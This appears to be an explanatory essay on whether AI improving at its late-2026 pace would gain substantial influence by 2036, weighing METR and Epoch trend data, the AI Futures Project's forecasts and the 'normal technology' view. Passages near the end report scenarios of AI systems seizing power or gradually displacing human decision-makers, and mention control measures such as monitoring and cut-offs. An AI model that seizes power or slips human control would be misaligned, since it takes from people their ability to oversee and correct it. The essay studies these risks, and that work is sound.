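# Would AI progress at current rates give AI substantial influence within a decade?

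## What the question asks and how influence can be measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, programming or proving theorems. Its abilities have grown quickly since about 2020, and researchers, economists and professional forecasters disagree about how much and how soon this will change the world. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will have substantial influence on the world by December 2036 if it keeps improving at its late-2026 rate.

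That forecast combines three questions. Would ten more years of progress at the current pace produce AI capable enough to have that much influence? Will the pace last? And would capable AI gain that influence, given that firms, hospitals and governments must adopt it first? Someone can think the current pace is fast enough and still expect little influence by 2036, because they expect funding for computers to run out or adoption to take a generation.

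### How developers make and use a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers and the arithmetic that uses them to turn input text into output. Developers set those numbers in two main stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and after each guess an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a checker scores each attempt, and the procedure adjusts the numbers to make successful attempts more likely. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

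Reinforcement learning suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. It has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Reinforcement learning also helped produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first of these in September 2024.

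A model becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to software tools and let it run in a loop. It issues a command, such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result, and picks the next command, with little or no human help until the job is done. The think tank CFG attributes AI progress so far to better hardware, more efficient use of algorithms and data, rising investment and new training methods. These reinforce each other, since better hardware allows bigger models, which attract more money for hardware.

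As of December 2026, the strongest models, working as agents, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it at a stated success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, at 50% success on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Models are weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

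### What "current rates" could mean

The forecast's condition, "AI progress at current rates," is imprecise. It could refer to what goes into AI, test scores, or the length of the tasks that models complete.

AI progress "at current rates" could mean that the inputs to AI keep growing as fast as they do now. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a regularly updated dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. These trends cannot all continue for ten years. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, those runs need a share of new chips that doubles every year, unless the runs also last longer. Costs would rise by a factor of about 276,000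 over the decade, which would turn a $100 million training run into one of nearly $28 trillion. Input growth at current rates until 2036 is therefore close to impossible, and most people who use the phrase must mean a steady rate of improvement in what AI can do.

Test scores are one way to express the rate of AI progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's companion index for mathematics, scaled to match, illustrates how such scores are calculated. It assumes that a model answers a question correctly with probability σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ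 is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Under this formula, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of answering a given test question correctly by the same factor. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* accepts that scores can rank models but argues that they don't measure the distance between them, so a small increase in score might reflect a large gain in ability or hardly any. If that is right, "14 points a year" has no fixed meaning outside the index.

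The measured rate of progress also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress sped up on three of the measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line best fitted the results on the fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on coding and mathematics, which developers have focused on in training.

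Task length is measured in units that anyone can understand. Kinniment and colleagues find that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon would pass a full working year (some 2,000 hours) before the end of 2028. It would reach roughly 146 million working years by December 2036, or about 15 million if the doubling time were four months. Nobody has tasks that long. This suggests that a few more years of the trend would be enough to produce very capable software agents, but that extending it into the 2030s doesn't give a usable forecast.

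Even current capabilities are hard to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's task-length estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Moving from the lower limit to the upper would take about thirteen months at the current rate of progress. The estimate also depends on whose tasks are counted. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from company data that task lengths for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from tests imply, and that at OpenAI they also grow far more slowly than those extrapolations imply.

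Forecasters have to deal with this ambiguity. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, can start from task length, how much AI speeds up programmers, or AI companies' revenue, and each of its builders chooses their own weights for the three.

The rate of progress may itself be changing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted instead that growth in task length would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement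 learning took up a sizable part of spending on compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, but the prediction has another year to run. "Current rates" is best taken to mean that the gains in ability of 2025 and 2026 continue at about their present speed, without accelerating further.

### Two kinds of influence

On that reading, it is fairly easy to grant that AI would become capable enough. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said that if trends hold, agents may match human researchers on challenging months-long projects in under a decade. To have influence, AI would also need diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects software and mathematics to gain most readily, since experiments delay them less. In experimental fields, the timing depends on social choices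 that are hard to predict, and the drugs that regulators approve by 2030 will come from today's pipelines. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates that about 20 years passed between the personal computer becoming invaluable for most jobs and most jobs using it. Early AI has spread faster, and the essay uses ten years as a naive middle estimate. If sufficiently capable AI arrived in 2029, a ten-year lag would put its full effect in 2039, about three years after the forecast period ends.

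"Substantial influence" can mean either of two things, and an answer to the forecast should say which.

One kind of influence is a large, measurable effect on output, jobs, science, security or opinion, while people go on making the decisions. This is beginning to happen in programming. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% over the seven months. A person still chooses the project and directs the agent. If the same thing happened in accounting, law and research, AI could transform what an hour of work produces without anyone handing over authority, much as electricity did.

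The other is delegated decisions, where AI systems in practice make many consequential choices, regardless of who formally holds authority. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might look in government. Politicians still hold office and vote, but they turn to AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to explain what the existing law is. Voters keep their rights, but the outcomes move away from anything they chose. Algorithms already make decisions on a smaller scale when they recommend products, trade shares and route goods.

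In the authors' account, competition brings this about without any AI system having to seize power. A firm that checks every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, so firms gradually drop the checks, and states face a similar pressure from other states. They add that economies and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed human labour, taxes and cooperation, and that this protection weakens as that need declines. The parts of this mechanism are plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how fast it would operate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume, openly or tacitly, uninterrupted technical progress, which is also the forecast's condition.

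Both meanings require less than "transformative AI", a term common in older forecasts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used the term only for AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described three levels of change. The lowest is practically irreversible change in one sector, such as warfare or education, the next is change across most important aspects of life, and the highest is change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A person can doubt that AI will replace people in half of all work by 2036 and still expect it to have substantial influence.

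### Yardsticks for 2036

The most obvious measure of AI's economic influence is growth in gross domestic product (GDP). The United States economy has grown by 2 to 3% a year for decades, so several years of growth at 5% or more would be easy to notice. A rise of half a percentage point would be worth a great deal of money but hard to attribute to AI, because population, trade and government spending also affect GDP. Using total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, removes some of these other effects.

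The share of work hours assisted by AI is a more direct measure of its use. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives a US baseline of 4.1%, from the forecasting panel that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A much higher share in 2036 would show wide use, though an hour counts whether AI did most of the work or only corrected the spelling. Employment by age and occupation is worth comparing as well as the unemployment rate, because a firm that stops hiring can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. Labour's share of national income may be the most informative measure because it has been so stable. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of US GDP for over a century.

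None of these would reliably detect delegated decisions. The economy could boom and look healthy on every usual measure while people lost their say in how it runs. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital.

The share of consequential decisions that take effect without human review would settle the matter, but nobody publishes it. Researchers could estimate it by sampling decisions about hiring, credit, welfare benefits, medical treatment, policing and military targets, and checking whether a person examined each case beforehand. They should also record how often reviewers overrule the system, because a reviewer who approves everything in seconds provides no real check. The closest figures so far come from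 an Anthropic study of AI agents, as summarised by the software company Cosmic JS. About 73% of the agents' tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. But a tool call can be as trivial as opening a file, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, so these figures are a poor guide to who decides on loans or arrests.

The Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver introduced in *On the Edge*, rates a technology's overall impact. Mowshowitz's *AI and the Technological Richter Scale* quotes his description at length. The scale is logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so each level represents ten times the impact of the one below, and technologies at higher levels are correspondingly rarer. Post-it notes are at the bottom of level 6, and the video recorder is near the top. The levels that matter for AI start at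 7. Their short names in the table come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports that experts consider level 8 the most likely for AI in 2040.

| Level | Short name | What it takes | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | A measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
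| 8 | Technology of the century | Broad disruption throughout society | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | An unalterable change in the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | A new epoch for the planet as well as for humanity | The rise of humans; AI taking over their dominant position |

A solid 8 would count as substantial influence under almost any interpretation, based on measurable effects alone, while a 7 would be debatable. Level 10 is far more demanding. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* says it would require AI that can do almost anything people can, including work that needs judgment and taste, as well as robots that do physical work nearly as well as people and large advances in materials and manufacturing.

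The scale's weakness is that technological impact can't be measured as earthquakes can. "Ten times the impact" has no unit, and the placings are Silver's opinion; Mowshowitz thinks he rates credit cards too low and blockchain far too high. Timing is a bigger problem for a forecast with a deadline. Mowshowitz argued that AI was already certain to reach an 8 eventually, even if progress stopped at the level then expected of GPT-5, as society learned to use what it had. Someone could accept that argument and still rate AI a 7 in 2036 because adoption was only half finished. The rating must therefore count only effects visible by December 2036.

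## The view that AI will outperform people at most work within a few years

Some of the people closest to AI development expect AI to do nearly all intellectual work better than people before 2030. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave the most detailed account of how this might happen, using the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. They predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution. Two of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, have since revised their predicted dates several times at the AI Futures Project, a small research group.

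Leaders of AI companies expect something similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if scaling laws hold for another year or two. Scaling laws are the observed pattern that more computing power brings more general ability. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said the company has an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

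### The argument

The argument starts with programming. Amodei says AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies. Before long, a company might prefer losing its software engineers to losing its coding agents. Researchers could then run experiments about as fast as their computers allowed. People would still decide which experiments to run, which takes "research taste", the AI Futures Project's term for skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. If AI matched the best human researchers at this too, the company would no longer need human researchers.

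Research would then speed up. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's agents make progress ten times as fast as people alone would, and go on to create a superhuman AI researcher. Proponents expect faster research to fix whatever AI still does badly. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo grants that current systems may be far from human level at learning on the job and at learning from little data. But he doubts that AI needs either ability to automate most AI research, and he expects automated research to produce both soon afterwards. So a weakness in current AI counts against this argument only if it keeps AI from doing AI research.

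The result would be AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including winning over customers, reorganising hospitals and drafting regulations. Such AI should therefore be able to remove many of the obstacles that usually slow a new technology's spread.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The group's computer model simulates a leading AI company many times, with different values for unknown quantities. Data support some of those values, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The model estimates dates for five main milestones.

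| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all AI research, with research taste equal to the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI leads the best human researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median one |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
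| Artificial superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI leads the best people by twice as much as they lead the median professional |

The original version of the model dated the Automated Coder by extending the trend in time horizons. The trouble is that nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would. Since August 2026 the group has given most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version of the calculation, in which uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

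uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u is today's uplift and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which the group derives from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would bring the date forward to November 2027. An uplift of 1.04 today, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, would delay it to spring 2030.

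Today's uplift is hard to measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, while newer ones speed developers up. But the trials behind this finding have become unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, estimated their own uplift at about fourfold on average. Plausible values for the model's starting point therefore range from almost no speed-up to a fourfold one.

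Once AI has automated research, the pace depends on whether its research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The group represents this with b, the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. *AI 2027* used a b of about 0.7. If the first doubling took six months, the next would take about four and the one after that about three, and even infinitely many doublings would take only 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months in total. Real limits would stop the doublings at some point, but research could speed up greatly first. In the median case of the December 2025 model, b was 1.2, so five doublings would take nearly four years if the first again took six months. Growth in computing power, which these calculations leave out, would shorten both periods. Successive doublings got faster (b below 1) in 38% of the simulations, so the group thought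 an explosive feedback loop less likely than not.

### The forecast of November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the group moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's new assessment of Anthropic, which other researchers dispute, that AI's contribution had sped up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. This requires staff productivity to rise by more than 1.7 times, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. Less than three months earlier, the estimated chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

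The forecasters then dated the superhuman AI researcher in several simpler ways, one of which uses a small model by the researcher Tom Davidson.

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
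| Uplift per point of ability | Growth in the extra speed-up that each point on Epoch AI's index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's model | Software progress that feeds on itself without extra computing power | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They estimate a 35 to 65% chance that AI that outperforms top experts, and could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

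The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on information about a single company, much of it from the company's own staff. But several of the methods ignore any further acceleration from automation, which would tend to make their dates too late. The filtered model gives the earliest date and is the easiest to doubt. It keeps only simulations that match a speed-up that was very unlikely under the model, and these tend to be the runs in which everything moves fast. If METR's estimate is too high, the filter selects the wrong runs. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They have not settled why their model failed to predict the acceleration.

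The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Someone who accepts a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 if there is no such slowdown, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, should put the overall chance at 35%.

Other close observers have also moved their dates, though not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in November, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance at over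 50%.

### How the dates have moved

The November update reversed an earlier shift towards later dates. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to become better than top experts, but their medians were later because they also gave some probability to much later dates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's median at 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to early 2035 over the same period. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians, which made the shift look larger than it was.

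Much of that delay came from the forecasters correcting their own work. The model behind *AI 2027* left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before AI could do all the coding. With these and other changes, the new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old one's.

Then progress in coding agents came faster than the group expected. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from his impression that Claude Opus 4.6 was very capable, which led him to cut the task length he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

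At the end of 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2032. Less than eleven months later, he thought a harder milestone would probably be reached in 2027. A forecast that has moved this much could move by several years again, in either direction. Still, every median the two gave between April 2025 and January 2026 for AI better than top experts was 2035 or earlier, which is before December 2036. But in December 2025 Lifland also left a 10% chance that full coding automation would come after 2085.

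### What the scenario got right and wrong

*AI 2027* has predicted technology and revenue well so far. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. By August 2026 the group's estimate was 70 to 90%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast $18 billion. Coding agents became useful while agents sold as personal assistants struggled to find users, as the scenario had described.

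That grading was a self-assessment, but Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Todd found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI unlikely to come true. In June 2026, Amodei was still saying that powerful AI needed another year or two of scaling.

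The scenario's predictions about how companies, governments and the public would behave were less accurate. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate the real lead among American companies at zero to two months. It also predicted that by mid-2026 China would be merging its AI projects and OpenBrain would be securing itself against criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and the group counts both predictions as wrong. Its largest numerical error was about public attention to AI. It is too early to check its boldest prediction, that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

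### Would superhuman research give AI influence elsewhere?

AI research is unusually easy to automate. An AI company owns the computers and the code, can check many results automatically, and needs nobody else's permission. Automating medicine or public administration requires decisions by thousands of separate organisations, many of them bound by law. The AI Futures Model translates research ability into general ability only "very roughly" and leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy, so its dates are for what AI could do. Mowshowitz likewise distinguishes the time until an AI system has a capability from the time until it affects the physical world.

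Supporters of the view can reply that past technologies spread only as people learned them, wrote software for them and reorganised work around them. AI better than top experts could do all of that itself. Existing firms would not have to change their habits either, because new firms built around AI could take their customers. This argument is persuasive for work that people deliver through a computer, such as accounting, design or legal research.

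Revenue offers some support for this view. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion, so revenue has exceeded the prediction even though the technology has advanced more slowly than predicted. But $65 billion is only about 0.2% of US GDP, and Todd sees no large effects on output or employment so far. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that leading companies' revenue, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if the trend held. The group gives this extrapolation some weight but admits there is something silly about it, because growth levelled off in every earlier technology boom.

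The premise is weaker where something other than intelligence limits progress. Better AI can choose a more promising drug, but doctors still have to watch patients for years to learn its long-term effects. Factories and power stations take time to build. Lifland accepts that hardware has longer lead times than software, but thinks automating hardware might make a substantial difference within a year. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027, yet his median date for full automation is 2040.

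Other obstacles exist because a regulator, a court or a trade union has the right to refuse AI, even when it understands the case for using it. Critics who expect institutions to set the pace start from this point. Amodei's complaint in his own essay that Congress can take several years to act is some evidence against the idea that AI will dissolve such obstacles. Slow legislation preserves old rules that require a human doctor or judge, but it also leaves AI free to spread wherever no rule exists yet. AI systems might also take control without permission. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks a takeover could happen within six to 12 months. A takeover would make the speed of adoption irrelevant, but it requires AI that is both able and disposed to seize power, and superhuman research ability alone doesn't show that an AI is both.

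The forecasters' good record helps least in judging whether superior AI will overcome resistance to its use, because that is largely a question about politics and organisations. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* and found that the technical forecasts held up, while those about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. The misses in *AI 2027* follow the same pattern. Success at predicting test scores is therefore little reason to trust the same people's predictions about resistance to AI.

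A ten-year deadline allows for the group's forecast being several years late. If AI better than top experts arrived at the end of 2030, three years after the date by which the group now gives it about even odds, six years would remain before December 2036. That is probably long enough for large, measurable effects on computer-based work, even if hospitals, construction and government lagged far behind. AI companies could delegate decisions to AI sooner, because a company that relies on a superhuman AI researcher is in practice letting it choose how to build the systems that everyone else will use.

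## The view that institutions will set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI could turn out to be as important as electricity and still take decades to change most workplaces. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor call electricity and the internet "normal" too, and describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing, but argue that AI affects people only once they use it, and that people and organisations change their habits slowly. How impressive a new model is therefore isn't evidence for or against their view.

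### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into four stages. Developers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals start using the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, a better language model is the invention, a research tool built on it is the product, and law firms then have to adopt the tool widely. The table is based on Narayanan's World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which covers how to measure each stage and what slows it.

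| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Standard tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps users | Models are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users must learn the tool and its risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms must change |

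The limit on methods matters least to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they expect slow effects even if research on methods could speed up without limit. They put more weight on how products improve through use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, at no risk to anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trips, which supplied better data. This took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last. Also, much of what an AI would need to know about a workplace is unwritten, and privacy concerns discourage firms from sharing the rest.

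AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs so much data, and that this need could fall. This is a fair point about how fast AI could learn to drive, but it doesn't do much to shorten the time needed to prove that AI drives safely. Even an excellent AI driver must cover a very large distance before anyone can show that it causes fewer deaths than people do.

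### Electric motors and redesigned factories

The main historical example comes from the economist Paul David. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, yet electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterwards. Steam-powered factories used one large engine to turn overhead shafts, which drove all the machines. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. This brought almost no measurable gain, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*.

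The gain came when each machine got its own small motor. Without the shafts, factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings, and managers could place machines in the order materials moved through them. Firms found the right layouts by experiment, and had to hire and train people differently because workers had more autonomy. An article from the IMF (2025) draws the same lesson from steam and computers, and predicts that AI will need new forms of organisation too.

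If this timetable applied literally and started with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the 40-year lag would end in 2062, and December 2036 would correspond to 1896.

But software spreads faster than machinery. Nobody has to rebuild a factory to use a chatbot, and a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that release is different from use. Nearly a year after reasoning models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, which shows that an obstacle to use can also disappear quickly.

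They had dismissed the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now accept that it has a real cause. High prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet, whereas a new AI capability reaches everyone at once. They think this immediate access has made diffusion only slightly faster.

AI agents might also do much of the integration themselves, as people who expect rapid change argue. The AI Futures Project adds that AI is general and humanlike enough to fit into existing jobs, so a lawyer could consult it like a paralegal. Much of the delay in adopting electric motors seems to have come from integration, since managers had to find out what a good electric factory looked like. Capable AI might greatly shorten such a search.

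AI agents can't grant the permission that some changes need, though. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Better AI helps less when people know what to do but can't agree to do it. Electrification is weaker evidence about this kind of delay than its prominence in the argument suggests.

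### The sepsis tool that failed in hospitals

Sepsis, a severe immune response to infection, kills about 270,000 people a year in the United States, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, built a tool to warn doctors which patients were likely to develop it. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

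Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the tool's inputs, which was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe them when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting their suspicions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool was no more accurate than a coin toss when it had only data from before any tests or treatment. Faults like this are hard to catch in complex models, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is a major reason organisations are slow to adopt such models for serious decisions. They examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

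The case only partly supports them. The fault delayed the tool's benefits, but caution didn't stop the tool from influencing care, because many American hospitals installed it before independent researchers found the fault.

A better model has not solved the problem either. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* discusses a 2026 trial of the tool's second version at several medical centres. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the new version would rate the patient with sepsis as higher-risk 82 to 92% of the time, but only 13 to 26% of its alerts were correct. This can happen when a condition is uncommon. If 30 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a tool catches 24 of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the other 970, it produces 121 alerts, of which about 20% are correct. The hospital still has to decide who responds to them.

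### Competitors that don't wait

The AI Futures Project objects that the boldest adopters determine how fast a technology spreads, and that hospitals buying prediction software are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. These figures are so far apart that the surveys probably asked about different things. Doctors who ask a chatbot for a second opinion also continue to make the decision themselves.

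Companies that take more risks with AI sometimes lose to cautious rivals. Cruise deployed self-driving cars more aggressively than Waymo, had a worse safety record, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think its attitude to safety was one cause, but they accept that the opposite happened in social media. TikTok put pressure on its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Whether caution helps a company therefore depends on how visible the harm is. AI that screens job applicants is more like social media than self-driving cars in this respect, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

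A few early adopters could also matter more than all the others. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI first. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap if their view is used to forecast AI's overall influence. The pace will differ between countries too. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that the Chinese Communist Party's grip on society and the economy gives it tighter control over deployment, which it could use to hold AI back or push it forward.

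### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. By the same reasoning, a very capable AI system could have little power if people limit what it can access.

Narayanan and Kapoor see two steps to losing control of AI. AI systems first gain power as their capabilities grow, and humans then lose control of that power. People who expect superintelligence tend to be pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making AI pursue the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step. They suggest giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs.

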